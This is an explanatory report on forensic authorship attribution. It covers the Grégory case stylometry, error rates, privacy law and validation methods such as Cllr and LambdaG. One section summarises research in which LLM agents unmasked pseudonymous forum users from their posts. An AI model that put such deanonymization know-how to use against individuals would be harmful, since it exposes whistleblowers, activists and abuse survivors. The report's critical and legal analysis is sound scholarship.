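The stylometry eventually helped reopen the case against Jacob. In 2025 the investigating chamber of the Dijon appeal court overruled the prosecutors' assessment of the evidence and ordered a judge to question her, according to *Dijon Court Orders Interrogation of Grégory Villemin's Great-Aunt* by the news aggregator Particle.news. On 24 October 2025 a judge placed Jacob, then 81, under formal investigation for criminal conspiracy. She told the judge that she had never written an anonymous letter or called anyone, Particle.news reported, and she left court without restrictions on her movements.

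The language analysis was only part of the case. Particle.news' *Grégory Case* lists these items, all of which the defence disputes:

- handwriting comparisons from 2017;
- stylometric studies attributing several letters of 1983 to Jacob and strongly supporting her authorship of the claim of responsibility;
- a relative's statement in 2022 that he thought he recognised her voice on a recording;
- a work schedule that could fit the times of some of the calls.

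The voice and the schedule could be evidence independent of the writing, but a schedule that fits "some" calls is weak evidence unless few other suspects' schedules fit as well. A relative who thinks he recognises a voice nearly four decades later, after newspapers have named the suspect, may partly be repeating what he has read.

Roten has defended the stylometry by telling The Dial that his company reached conclusions similar to those "they had already reached by other means". This agreement would be much stronger evidence if the analysts had chosen her from a large pool without knowing whom the investigators suspected than if they had compared the letters with a few relatives already under suspicion. The leaked part of the report doesn't show which they did.

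#### The researchers' criticism

The Jacobs' lawyers had rejected the stylometry from the start, and French specialists also had doubts. A professor at CY Cergy Paris University wrote a conference paper about the dispute, titled *Bullshit, charlatanry, fraud, approximations. It's even worse than I thought*. The abstract describes forensic linguistics as rare and controversial in French courts. It proposes to set out separately what would make a result valid as science and what would make it valid in a trial, and to identify where current practice falls short. The paper criticizes the company less than the lack of any established standard for judging such work.

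Florian Cafiero, who has often explained the stylometry in this case to French journalists, told The Dial that besides using a statistically reliable method, an expert must be able to explain why a text strongly resembles what a particular suspect would have written. His page of media work, *Stylometry and psycholinguistics*, lists an article he wrote for *Le Monde* with Jean-Baptiste Camps on the potential and limits of forensic linguistics.

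Roten has publicly answered the press and the lawyers, but not these researchers. He complained that the press had not understood the report and that the lawyers were insisting the method couldn't work, and he maintained that his results were reliable. He responded to the worry that a poison-pen writer would disguise their style by saying that attempts at disguise give his company more information. That may be true of long texts, where unconscious habits are more likely to appear. Neither answer includes an error rate for very short letters by people from the same area, which is what a court would need most.

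The Dijon prosecutor, Philippe Astruc, was cautious too. He told French radio that it was an illusion to imagine a single report would suddenly settle the case.

#### The ruling of 15 July 2026

RTL reported that Jacob had asked the investigating chamber to cancel the formal investigation. On 15 July 2026, the chamber ruled that the time limit for prosecuting the alleged acts had expired. When the judge opened the investigation, the general prosecutor had warned that this could happen. French law sets a shorter limit for conspiracy of this kind than for murder. Jacob's lawyer, Frédéric Berna, told AFP that the formal investigation therefore ended automatically, and that nothing in the file showed she had taken part in the affair.

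The ruling did not settle who wrote the letters or whether the stylometry was correct. Further DNA and stylometric examinations were under way. François Saint-Pierre, the lawyer for Grégory's parents, told AFP that after seeing the results, the appeal court would decide whether to place the Jacobs under formal investigation again, this time for kidnapping and murder, for which the time limit has not expired.

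No court has convicted Jacob or sent her for trial, so she has had no opportunity to test the stylometry before a jury. The press across France has nevertheless linked her name to the murder of a child, partly because of a report that the public has not seen in full.

### How many wrongful accusations come from machine learning?

No publicly documented criminal case appears to show that a machine-learning system attributed a text to someone who was later proved not to have written it. Cusum, Foster's work and the search that led to Holm were manual or older methods. The Grégory case involves machine learning, according to the company, but the authorship is unresolved.

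The claim that Paul Furber and Ron Watkins wrote the QAnon messages is also unresolved. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that the French and Swiss teams had compared the messages with texts by 13 writers. The French team's software had correctly identified Furber's writing in 98 per cent of tests and Watkins's in 99 per cent. Both men denied being Q. Furber didn't dispute the resemblance but said that Q's messages had changed the way he wrote. The test scores can't rule out this explanation, or an author outside the 13, because the tests used texts by writers who were in the pool and weren't imitating one another. The claim was made in journalism, so no prosecutor had to prove it, but both men still bear its consequences.

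A count of zero proven errors is not reassuring, because investigators have not used these systems in hundreds of known cases and later established the true author in each. Even if the public record contained five such cases and the system had been right in all of them, that would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a system that accuses the wrong person 45 per cent of the time.

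Errors are also hard to see when the police use attribution only to generate leads. Suppose they run author searches in 200 investigations, and each search returns eight names. If each text has one author, innocent people fill at least 1,400 of the 1,600 places on these lists. Detectives might check the telephone records of 140 of these people and interview 28. If they then find better evidence against somebody else, or drop the case, they charge none of the 28. No wrongful accusation is documented, and most of the people affected never learn that a computer listed them.

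Even when police arrest someone, the lead may not appear in the case file. A detective can describe the search result as a tip and rely on whatever the investigation found afterwards. The omission may not change the verdict if that evidence is strong, but if it is weak, the defence has no reason to ask how many other people the system listed or how often it is wrong. A guilty plea makes it even less likely that anyone will examine the search.

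Facial recognition went through a similar stage. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that American police often left the technology out of their reports, even though it had already contributed to several false arrests. In one of the first of these to become public, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches. When detectives showed him the picture from the shop's camera, he held it beside his face to show that it was somebody else. A person wrongly matched to an anonymous letter has no such simple way to show the mistake, and the match may never be disproved unless the real author confesses or investigators trace the letter by other means.

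## What personal data the systems take in and reveal

To compare a threatening email with a suspect's writing, the police need texts by many people who have nothing to do with the threat. A message used to measure how often one of them writes "but" may also reveal personal information, such as an illness or attendance at a union meeting.

### Whose writing goes in

Avery wrote the shift reports for a supervisor and the other messages for colleagues. The employer can give both to the police without telling Avery, who may first learn of the comparison in a police interview. Under European law, consent alone doesn't justify police use of a person's data, because someone facing the police has little freedom to refuse.

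The system also takes in the same kinds of text from the other four employees, even though at least four of the five candidates are innocent if the email had one author. Unless the police interview them, they may never find out that their writing was used. Their messages may also quote friends and customers, who are even less likely to find out.

People whose writing is used only for comparison have even less connection to the case. When Isobelle Clarke checked Karvounakis's phrases against the English of other Greek speakers, those people's texts became part of a bombing investigation. Such a check works best with writers who resemble the suspect, so protecting Avery properly requires collecting texts from innocent people of a similar age, trade and background.

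The people whose texts train the models are by far the largest group. The Blog Authorship Corpus, a standard research collection, contains posts that researchers took in 2004 from 19,320 bloggers, 8,240 of them aged 13 to 17. Some newer collections cover far more authors, and several consist of Reddit comments. All these people chose to publish, most Reddit users under a pseudonym, but a teenager who kept a public diary in 2004 could hardly have expected researchers to use it to train software to recognise writers.

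### Advertisements for sex

The data in Saxena's thesis on linking suspected traffickers are much more sensitive. A software company supplied 513,705 escort advertisements posted on the American website Backpage between December 2015 and April 2016. Saxena used phone numbers as labels and so kept only advertisements that included one, which left 87,595 distinct texts under 5,244 labels. A second dataset, from seven of the same cities, adds 55,115 pictures.

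Nobody told the people in these advertisements about the research or asked for their consent. Saxena considers contacting them impracticable, because the website has closed and many advertisers used pseudonyms and short-lived phone numbers. That is probably true, but people who don't know they are in a dataset can't ask to be removed from it.

The person in an advertisement may be a trafficking victim or may sell sex by choice, and someone else may have written the text. The dataset used to recognise a trafficker's writing style can therefore include a victim's picture and ethnicity.

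Saxena masked phone numbers, email addresses, ages, dates and links in the advertisements. Saxena left in names and places because the software for finding them made too many mistakes on such untidy text, and left in mentions of ethnicity to preserve the writing style. Saxena did not blur faces, because many advertisers had already blurred or cropped them and the way they did so might help identify the advertisers. Researchers who want the data must sign confidentiality and data protection agreements, and an ethics board reviews each request.

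### Testing for bias takes sensitive data

Measuring whether a system wrongly names non-native speakers more often requires knowing which writers are non-native speakers. When Wyss and Overdorf planned their fairness audit, they found that most existing datasets lacked this information. Some inferred gender from first names, which is unreliable, and one recorded gender and age but not native language.

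The researchers instead used the tags beside Reddit usernames. Their gender dataset contains 6,982 people, 1,149 of whom describe themselves as trans. Many of the tags came from advice forums, and others from two forums on transgender issues. The researchers then downloaded each tagged user's posting history. Someone who states their gender to get better advice on one forum has not obviously offered that information for use with everything else they have written.

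Wyss and Overdorf removed anyone whose tag fitted more than one of their categories, to avoid describing people in ways they would not choose themselves. As a result, the audit can't detect bias against people who don't fit the categories.

An audit also needs many people. If a system falsely flags 1 per cent of innocent people in one group and 2 per cent in another, a standard calculation shows that the audit needs about 2,300 innocent people from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Volunteers could give proper consent, as the people who wrote for the HIATUS programme presumably did, but thousands would be hard to recruit from a small minority, and they might not write as they do when angry. A reasonable compromise is for an independent auditor to hold the sensitive labels and give the police only the error rates.

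### What a text suggests about its writer

Author profiling can work well when a text contains a rare clue. *Authorship Studies and the Dark Side of Social Media Analytics* (Juola, 2020) gives the example of a ransom note that told the victim's family to leave the money on the "devil strip". Only people around Akron, Ohio, use this term for the grass between pavement and road, so a linguist could tell the police where the writer came from.

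Machine-learning profilers combine many weaker clues. Juola describes programs that infer gender, age, native language and personality from blogs, and others that detect signs of depression, bipolar disorder and Alzheimer's disease. In 2020 the mental health programs did better than chance but were probably not accurate enough for diagnosis. Language models have since improved on many of these tasks. Du and colleagues reported in 2025 that a system of four AI agents extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy.

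Those agents could read everything an account had posted, and people often mention their job or city. A short threat contains much less personal information. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models on three answers of a few sentences each, handwritten by students aged 17, 28 and 45 for a college biology exam. The exam asked what happiness is and whether they were happy. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old joked about ice hockey tickets.

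In the basic test, the models matched the three answers with three labels giving age and gender. In another, they estimated the ages without labels, and Lee counted an estimate as correct if it was within three years of the true age or gave a range that included it.

| Model | Gave the 17-year-old's answer the right label | Estimated the 17-year-old's age correctly without labels | Average confidence when matching all three answers |
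|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 33 of 36 (92%) | 26% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 of 17 (71%) | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 of 40 (50%) | 17% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 of 42 (19%) | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 42 (19%) | 0% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 4 of 42 (10%) | 0% | 88% |

Three models labelled the teenager's answer correctly less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. They usually assigned it to the 28-year-old woman, apparently because formal writing led them to predict an older writer. For three of the six models, including Gemini, higher confidence went with more mistakes.

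The second column of results is more relevant to the police, who don't have three labels to choose from when an anonymous threat arrives. In that column, even the best model failed two times in three. The wording of the request also affected accuracy. Fable 5's accuracy across all three answers fell from 94 to 69 per cent when Lee mentioned that they came from a community-college biology final. When Lee instead included a reminder that writers adapt to their audience, the model made no mistakes.

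Lee used only three texts, and they were unusual because the youngest student had the most formal style. The percentages therefore aren't general error rates, but they show that a model can estimate a writer's age with high confidence on poor grounds. Lee did not have the students' consent for research and is now asking for it retrospectively.

A wrong profile can lead to a false match. If a teenager wrote a threat but the police decide the writer was an adult and leave teenagers out of the candidate pool, a system that must pick a candidate will pick an innocent adult.

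Outside policing, Juola worries most about profiling that people never learn about. Many employers already read applicants' social media, and software could search the same posts for signs of illness. Suppose 80 of 1,000 applicants have depression, and a program detects 80 per cent of them but also flags 20 per cent of the others. It would flag 64 people with depression and 184 without it. Rejected applicants would have no reason to suspect the program, so they would find it hard to use a law against discrimination.

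Criminals could profile people too. In 2019, attackers sent Twitter followers of the Epilepsy Foundation flashing images that could cause seizures. Juola imagines the same attackers with a program that could identify people with epilepsy from their writing. No such program existed, and Juola calls the scenario close to science fiction.

### Unmasking anonymous accounts

A profile that describes a kind of person can identify one individual if it has enough details. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this automatically. To check the answers without exposing anyone, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify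 the person.

The agent named the right person 226 times and the wrong person 25 times, and gave no name in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers also tried it on interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. It gave names for 11 of the scientists, and the researchers judged nine to be right but could not confirm this.

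A larger experiment started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. One model summarised the posts, and the system found the 100 accounts whose summaries were closest to each profile. Other models chose the best candidate and gave a confidence level. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 per cent of its matches were right, the system correctly matched 45.1 per cent of the people (about 445) and made four or five false matches. An older method without language models found 0.1 per cent.

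These users had openly linked their accounts to their names, so they probably revealed more in their posts than people who want to stay hidden. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their success rates. They also split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two parts, at least a year apart, and tried to match the parts among 10,000 candidates. The system matched about a third of the users, and 99 per cent of its matches were correct. In a test on film forums, it was far better at recognising people who had discussed many of the same films in both places.

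#### When most accounts have no match

In nearly all of these tests, every person had a match to find. A real search will include many people who don't. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision, the share of the system's answers that are right:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a true match, T is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, and M is the share that it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a true match that the system matches to somebody.

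They report that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find about 9 per cent of the matches, and 90 per cent of its answers would be right. This would require a false-match rate of about one in a million. In a search of 10,000 accounts containing one true match, the system would make 0.09 correct identifications on average, so for 90 per cent precision it could make only 0.01 false ones among the other 9,999 accounts.

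The test included only about 5,000 accounts without a match, which is far too few to measure such a rate. A single false match among them would have cut precision to about 4 per cent, so the result must come from a threshold that produced none. But finding no false matches in 5,000 accounts is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of three in 5,000. At that rate, the search of 10,000 accounts would produce, on average, six false matches and 0.09 correct ones. The experiments are strong evidence that models can find a match when one exists, but they don't show that a police search for a rare offender would mostly name the right people.

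#### Facts instead of style

Lermen and colleagues' system works mainly from what people say about their work, interests and lives. It isn't authorship attribution in the strict sense, because stylometrists try to remove the influence of topic. An accused person can dispute this kind of evidence more easily than the coordinates of an embedding. If the system names someone because the anonymous writer trained as a welder in Leeds, for example, that person can show that they didn't.

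Matching people on personal details also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. If the system chose Blake for being a welder from Leeds, a detective who then confirms both facts has learned only that the system read Blake's profile correctly, and other welders from Leeds may fit just as well.

#### Whistleblowers and victims

The same search can expose an offender or someone hiding from one. Suppose a warehouse employee writes anonymously on Reddit that the fire doors are locked at night. The employer has a staff list and everyone's shift reports, much the same material the police have for the threatening email, and can read them without a warrant.

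People who have escaped an abusive partner may be at greater risk. The former partner already knows their job, interests and past, and wants to find the account where they now write. The LinkedIn experiment also started with a known person and searched for their account. Lermen and colleagues name abuse survivors, activists and whistleblowers among the people who depend on anonymity, and warn that governments could use the technique against dissidents. They withheld their code, but doubt that AI companies can block such searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or ranking.

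Offenders who expect a search can say little about themselves and have a model rewrite their posts, although Desai and colleagues found that this protects them only partly. Most other people take no such precautions, so a tool that works best on people who write freely will expose many ordinary users more easily than a careful criminal.

The results also cast doubt on masking as a protection for research data. The agent identified two-thirds of the Hacker News users even after Lermen and colleagues removed names and links. Even after masking, the escort advertisements include names, places and ethnicities. Many of the names are false, which offers some protection, but restricting access to the data probably protects people more than masking does.

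### What European law requires of the police

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers employers, universities and software companies. A separate law, *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), covers police and prosecutors, and member states apply it through their own legislation. Britain kept similar rules after it left the EU.

The directive requires police to have a legal basis, to collect data for a specific purpose and to collect only what that purpose requires. In authorship attribution, the last rule conflicts with accuracy. Copying 20 of Avery's messages intrudes less than copying the whole mailbox, but a small sample makes a false match more likely. Wyss and Overdorf needed about 5,000 words from each person to get what they called good enough results.

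The police must also distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted people, victims and others connected with an offence, such as witnesses. Comparison writers fit none of these descriptions. Another rule requires the police to separate facts from assessments, so the file should record that a program ranked Avery first, not that Avery wrote the email.

#### Is writing style biometric data?

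Article 10 of the directive gives extra protection to special categories of data. These include data about health, data revealing ethnic origin or political opinions, and biometric data that the police use to identify someone uniquely. The police may use such data only when strictly necessary and with safeguards. The use must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person has clearly made public.

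According to the AI Now Institute (2023), the directive and the GDPR share the EU's first legal definition of biometric data. It covers personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. The British version, which the UK regulator, the ICO, quotes, gives facial images and fingerprint data as examples.

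PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, a guide for researchers, divides the GDPR's definition of biometric data into four conditions. A style embedding of Avery's messages meets the first two, since it is information about an identifiable person and results from technical processing. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, explains that a characteristic becomes biometric data only through processing aimed at identification, so the messages themselves would not count.

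The next condition is that the data relate to a bodily or behavioural characteristic. Helbing's behavioural examples are voice, gait and the movements of signing one's name, which all involve the body more directly than choosing "but" over "however" does. Still, the term in the definition is simply "behavioural", and a habit of word choice is behaviour in the ordinary sense.

The hardest condition is unique identification. *Behavioural characteristics as an object of personal data protection* argues that digital behavioural data differ from biometric data because they don't usually identify a person stably and unequivocally. A search that returns 30 names supports this view. But fingerprints and faces are biometric data even though they also produce false matches, as in the cases of Brandon Mayfield and Robert Williams. The better reading is that an embedding counts as biometric data when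 the police use it to single out one writer, especially if the system is accurate enough to do so often. No court appears to have decided the question.

Prosecutors could not easily reject this reading, because they would have to argue that a writing style distinctive enough to help convict Avery does not identify Avery under data protection law.

Many texts come under Article 10 anyway because of their content, and inferences drawn from a text can too. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case under the GDPR and its predecessor, that information which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation belongs to the special categories. By the same reasoning, a program that infers a writer's illness from an email produces health data. The exception for data that someone has made public may not cover a pseudonymous post about depression, because the writer has arguably not made public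 that the post is about them.

#### Decisions by computer

Article 11, listed under *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020) on the UK's legislation website, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. The law must authorise such decisions and provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. The decisions may not use special categories of data unless further measures protect the person.

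This rule would probably apply to a program that automatically put the top-ranked employee on a watch list, but it would seem not to apply if a detective read the list before choosing whom to interview. In 2023, however, the Court of Justice ruled in a GDPR case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself be an automated decision if its recipient relies on it heavily. If courts extend that reasoning to the police, the rule will also apply when a detective always investigates the first name on the list.

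#### How long the police may keep the data

The directive requires each country to set its own time limits for deleting data or for regularly reviewing whether the police still need it. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against a Bulgarian system that, without such reviews, kept convicted people's fingerprints and DNA until they died.

In authorship attribution, storing data for longer increases the risk to innocent people. Suppose the police keep embeddings of the 1,000 warehouse employees and run 20 searches a year against them for five years. If the system flags 1 per cent of innocent people in each search and the errors are independent, an innocent employee has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag. If the police deleted the embeddings after the first search, the chance would be 1 per cent.

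Deleting Avery's messages is also not enough if the embedding remains or the messages were used to train a model. People can ask the police what data they hold, but the police may refuse if answering would harm an investigation, so someone whose name appeared on a list may be unable to find out.

### The United States

American law has no general equivalent of the directive. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but courts generally don't regard reading public posts as a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of phone location records, partly because together they reveal so much about a person's life. Defence lawyers could make the same argument about a complete posting history, but people choose to post, whereas a phone's location is recorded automatically.

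Prosecutors could cite *United States v. Mara* (1973), in which the Supreme Court found no reasonable expectation of privacy in handwriting because people constantly show it to others. Illinois's biometric privacy law, one of the strictest in the country, expressly excludes writing samples and doesn't apply to state or local government agencies.

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, and courts in many states require a good reason before ordering a website to identify a user. An attribution tool makes that order unnecessary because it needs only the published text.

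### Saxena's guidelines

The law leaves many practical choices to developers and police. Saxena tries to guide these choices with a questionnaire, divided among the designers, managers, developers, testers and users of an attribution system. The privacy questions cover whether the project needs a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to people whose data it uses), how it protects stored data, what it tells people, and whether anyone regularly checks that the data are still needed. The fairness questions cover whether the training texts represent the full range of writers, whether authorship correlates with traits such as age or ethnicity, and whether outsiders have tested the system blind.

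Saxena tested the questionnaire on the escort advertisements and reported the gaps. It is unclear from the published research on the advertisements whether anyone had carried out an impact assessment or told people about the data. The research included no analysis of the authors' demographic traits, no blind test by outsiders and no way for people to correct a false attribution. The questionnaire identified these gaps, but only after the dataset had been built.

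Impact assessments can also understate privacy risks. For a separate dataset of advertisements from darknet markets, the university's assessment concluded that the sellers' names were pseudonyms and did not reveal anyone's identity. The research, however, is meant to help the police link such pseudonyms and trace the people behind them.

The guidelines' privacy questions favour collecting as little data as possible, while answering their fairness questions requires information about age and ethnicity. Wyss and Overdorf faced the same conflict. Saxena says developers must weigh such conflicts case by case but offers no rule for doing so. A police force would also need to decide who may start a search, and for which offences.

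### What investigators gain

Authorship attribution has substantial potential benefits. A trafficker may advertise in several cities under different phone numbers, and a detective who links the advertisements may find victims whom no single advertisement would reveal. Attribution can also help the writer. Juola describes a political activist who sought asylum because of articles he had published anonymously against a foreign government. His claim depended on showing that he had written them.

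Saxena tested how well a model trained on advertisements from the American South could link advertisements in other regions. The model averaged 0.74 on R-precision, the share of correct results when the number of results checked equals the number of advertisements to find. If an advertiser had posted 20 other advertisements, about 15 of the first 20 results would be theirs and five would be other people's. These results would save a detective a great deal of searching, but they could also connect someone who sells sex independently with a trafficking network. Saxena warns the police not to rely on the results alone as evidence.

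The pictures added relatively little. A comparable model trained only on text scored 0.68, and searching by picture alone scored 0.15. The tests also count two advertisements as linked only when phone numbers connect them, and the police can find those links without analysing anyone's style or photographs. The police most need links between advertisements that share no phone number, and the tests don't measure how many of those the model would find.

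## Testing a method under the conditions of the case

The error rate of an authorship verification method varies with the type of text. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* reports that LambdaG, a recent method from a team led by the Manchester linguist Andrea Nini, wrongly matched 4.5 per cent of pairs by different people when the texts were chat logs, 6 per cent for emails, 19 per cent for academic papers, 24 per cent for news articles and 25 per cent for Yelp reviews. These figures don't establish the error rate for a different kind of comparison, such as one between a 200-word threat and shift reports.

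Scores from research competitions have the same limitation. In *Who Wrote This?*, Ainsworth and Juola present authorship attribution as a model for how a forensic science should measure its errors. Juola's slides, *Error Treatment in Forensic Authorship Attribution*, treat the PAN competitions as a source of such measurements. Grant disagrees because the PAN organisers have not chosen texts and tasks from criminal casework, and they score systems on classification, not on the strength of the evidence. He thinks they could fix both problems. For now, Grant's argument is stronger, because PAN scores fell so sharply when the genres differed.

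Test results also depend on which writers are included. Grant recalls warning with Baker in 2001 that word lengths may distinguish Dickens from Shakespeare, but that this is little evidence that they can distinguish two people of similar background. A method tested on strangers from all over the internet may likewise seem more accurate than it would be on five colleagues.

### Two requirements

*Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (Ishihara, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) applies to authorship two requirements used in the rest of forensic science. A test must reflect the conditions of the case and use data relevant to it.

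The conditions in the warehouse case include comparing a short, angry email with routine shift reports. Relevant data would come from people who resemble the possible senders, writing in those same genres. Comparing students' emails with their essays would meet neither requirement, while comparing warehouse workers' shift reports with more shift reports would involve the right people but not the right conditions.

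The analyst needs three separate collections of texts: pairs by known authors to test the method, reference texts to show how common each writing habit is, and another set of pairs to calibrate the scores.

### How to measure misleading evidence

Counting errors is not enough to judge a system that reports likelihood ratios. If two texts have different authors, a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 2,000 both point the wrong way, but the larger one could do far more damage in court. Forensic scientists therefore use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which penalises a misleading ratio more heavily the stronger it is:

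Cllr = ½ × (average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs)

Here is an invented test with four pairs:

| Pair | Likelihood ratio | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same author | 20 | 0.07 |
| Same author | 2 | 0.58 |
| Different authors | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Different authors | 10 | 3.46 |

The average penalty is 0.33 for the same-author pairs and 1.80 for the others, so Cllr is about 1.06. A program that gave every pair a ratio of 1 would give the court no information and score exactly 1. The invented system supports the correct answer for three of the four pairs but scores slightly worse than that program, because its one error is a strong one. If the last ratio had been 2 instead of 10, Cllr would have been 0.59.

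Cllr is the sum of two parts. One measures how poorly the system separates same-author pairs from different-author pairs, and the other measures how badly its likelihood ratios overstate or understate the strength of the evidence.

### What the wrong topics do to the evidence

Ishihara and colleagues tested the two requirements on 21,347 Amazon reviews by 3,227 people, each review about 700 to 800 words long. Their program counted the 140 most common words and punctuation marks. A statistical model, the Dirichlet-multinomial, then scored each pair of reviews for how similar they were and how typical that similarity was of other reviewers. Logistic regression converted the scores into likelihood ratios.

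The imaginary case involved a questioned text about beauty products and known writing about films, two topics whose reviews differ greatly. The researchers also paired grocery reviews with mobile phone reviews, and home goods reviews with electronics reviews (which overlap heavily), and built a further set of pairs chosen without regard to topic. Each setting had 1,776 same-author and 1,776 different-author pairs.

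They first ran the whole test in each setting. The average Cllr was 0.78 for beauty and films, 0.66 for groceries and phones, 0.64 for any topics and 0.53 for home goods and electronics. A court that was given the 0.53 figure in a beauty-and-films case would think the system much better than it was.

In the next experiment, every test pair came from beauty and films, but the reference and calibration texts came from each of the four settings in turn.

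| Topics of the reference and calibration texts | Cost of poor separation | Cost of poor calibration | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty and films, as in the case | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Groceries and phones | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Any topics | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Home goods and electronics | 0.74 | 0.55 | 1.29 |

Using the wrong texts hardly changed the system's ability to tell authors apart, but it distorted its estimates of how strong the evidence was. Misleading ratios mostly stayed within a factor of 100 with the right texts, while the wrong texts made ratios more extreme in both directions. A jury could therefore hear a larger number against an innocent person.

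The "any topics" result suggests that analysts cannot rely on a large, varied collection to cover every case. In that condition, the method gave almost no useful information on average, and in some runs Cllr rose above 1.

Even the properly matched test gave weak evidence. Its Cllr of 0.78 is what a program would score if it always supported the correct answer, but with a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Longer feature lists or newer models might do better, since the experiment covered only one model and one kind of mismatch. But the reviews were three times as long as a typical threat, so the method might do worse on real threats.

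### Juola's comparison writers

Patrick Juola's protocol is meant to keep analysts from choosing whichever method gives the answer they want. In *The Rowling Case* (2015), Juola points out that researchers have proposed more than 1,000 sets of features, so an analyst could run hundreds of analyses and publish the convenient one. He proposes settling the procedure in advance. In 2013, a newspaper asked whether J. K. Rowling had written a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. Juola used a version of his protocol to investigate, and Rowling was in fact the author.

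The analyst collects texts by a few comparison writers and adds the suspect's known writing. Several analyses then each rank the suspect and the comparison writers by how similar their writing is to the questioned text. A later version uses ten comparison writers and five analyses, which cover vocabulary, word lengths, four-character sequences, the 50 most common words, and punctuation. The suspect's five ranks add up to a number between 5 (first every time) and 55 (last every time). The program converts this total into a p-value, the probability of ranking at least that high by chance. Under the protocol, a p-value below 0.05 counts as "strong indications of same authorship".

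Juola (2018), in *Large-Scale Accuracy Benchmark Results for Juola's Authorship Verification Protocols*, tested an authorship verification protocol on 3,990 bloggers, comparing the first hundred sentences of a blog with the last hundred of the same blog or somebody else's. The protocol gave strong indications of same authorship for 74 per cent of the same-author pairs (2,948) and about 19 per cent of the different-author pairs (748).

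If the p-values were accurate, only 5 per cent of different-author pairs would have scored below 0.05. The calculation wrongly assumes that the five analyses are independent. Someone whose common words resemble the sender's will often have similar word lengths too. Juola had relied on the same assumption in his slides, reasoning that if one test is wrong 30 per cent of the time, two independent tests will both be wrong 9 per cent of the time, and three will all be wrong 2.7 per cent of the time.

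The likelihood ratio for a "strong" result is therefore about 4, whereas independent analyses would have given nearly 15. If one of the five warehouse employees certainly sent the email and all were equally likely beforehand, a strong result for Avery, with nobody else tested, would raise the probability from 20 per cent to about 50 per cent. The next band, from 0.05 to 0.10, is supposed to indicate milder support for same authorship, but different-author pairs landed there more often than same-author pairs did, which only a test on known texts could have revealed.

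Juola still considers the protocol accurate in a high proportion of cases, if users interpret its results appropriately. However, the test was fairly easy, because both texts in a same-author pair came from the same blog and a hundred sentences is many times the length of the warehouse email.

### A method that the other side can repeat

LambdaG looks for grammatical habits. It first removes most of the topic by replacing most content words with their grammatical category, so "the manager ignored the broken heater" becomes roughly "the NOUN VERB the ADJECTIVE NOUN". The program then uses Avery's known writing to build a model that estimates how likely each word or category is, given those before it. It builds 100 more models from random samples of other people's sentences, with each sample the same size as Avery's.

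The score compares these models at every word and punctuation mark of the questioned text. Suppose the email has a comma after an opening "But". Avery's model gives that comma a probability of 0.4 and the others all give it 0.1, so the ratio is 4. Avery's model gives the next word a probability of 0.05 and the others give it 0.1, so the ratio is 0.5. The combined ratio is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which favours Avery. The program adds the logarithms of the ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying them.

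Nobody should report the total as a likelihood ratio before calibration, even though it looks like one. Calibration reduced the Cllr from 3.63 to 0.43 on emails and from 18.04 to 0.89 on academic papers. The program ranks pairs quite well, but its uncalibrated scores would have badly misled a court.

LambdaG's developers compared it with seven other methods on twelve collections of texts, and it was the most accurate on seven and second on four. It also performed better than expected when the comparison writers were unsuitable. When the developers analysed chat logs using academic papers as the reference texts, its accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.69. In a similar test, the impostors method, which is older and widely used, had dropped from 0.92 to 0.54, which is close to guessing. Cllr never rose above 1 in LambdaG's tests, unlike in the Amazon experiment. One likely reason is that the LambdaG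 tests seem to have changed only the reference texts, while Ishihara and colleagues changed the calibration texts as well.

*idiolect* (Nini, 2026) describes a free software package that runs LambdaG, the impostors method and others, calibrates their results and calculates Cllr. Its code is open so that an opposing expert can repeat an analysis and examine every step. To do that, the expert also needs Avery's messages, the comparison writers' texts and the calibration pairs. Some of these may be private messages from people with no part in the case, so a court may have to restrict who sees them. LambdaG samples sentences at random, so two experts working honestly can get slightly different results unless they use the same random settings.

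### Can a defendant challenge a neural model?

A defence expert with access to a neural model can measure how often it errs, as with any other method, but finding out why the model picked Avery is much harder.

LambdaG's raw score is the sum of each word's contribution. *idiolect* can display these contributions as a heat map over the email. If much of Avery's score came from a closing line that the company supplies to all staff, the defence could delete the line and recalculate. An expert can also delete phrases and rerun a neural model, but the effects of separate deletions need not add up to the score. Style descriptions written by a second language model, like the baseline explanations in the XAM study, read well but may not match the calculation that produced the result.

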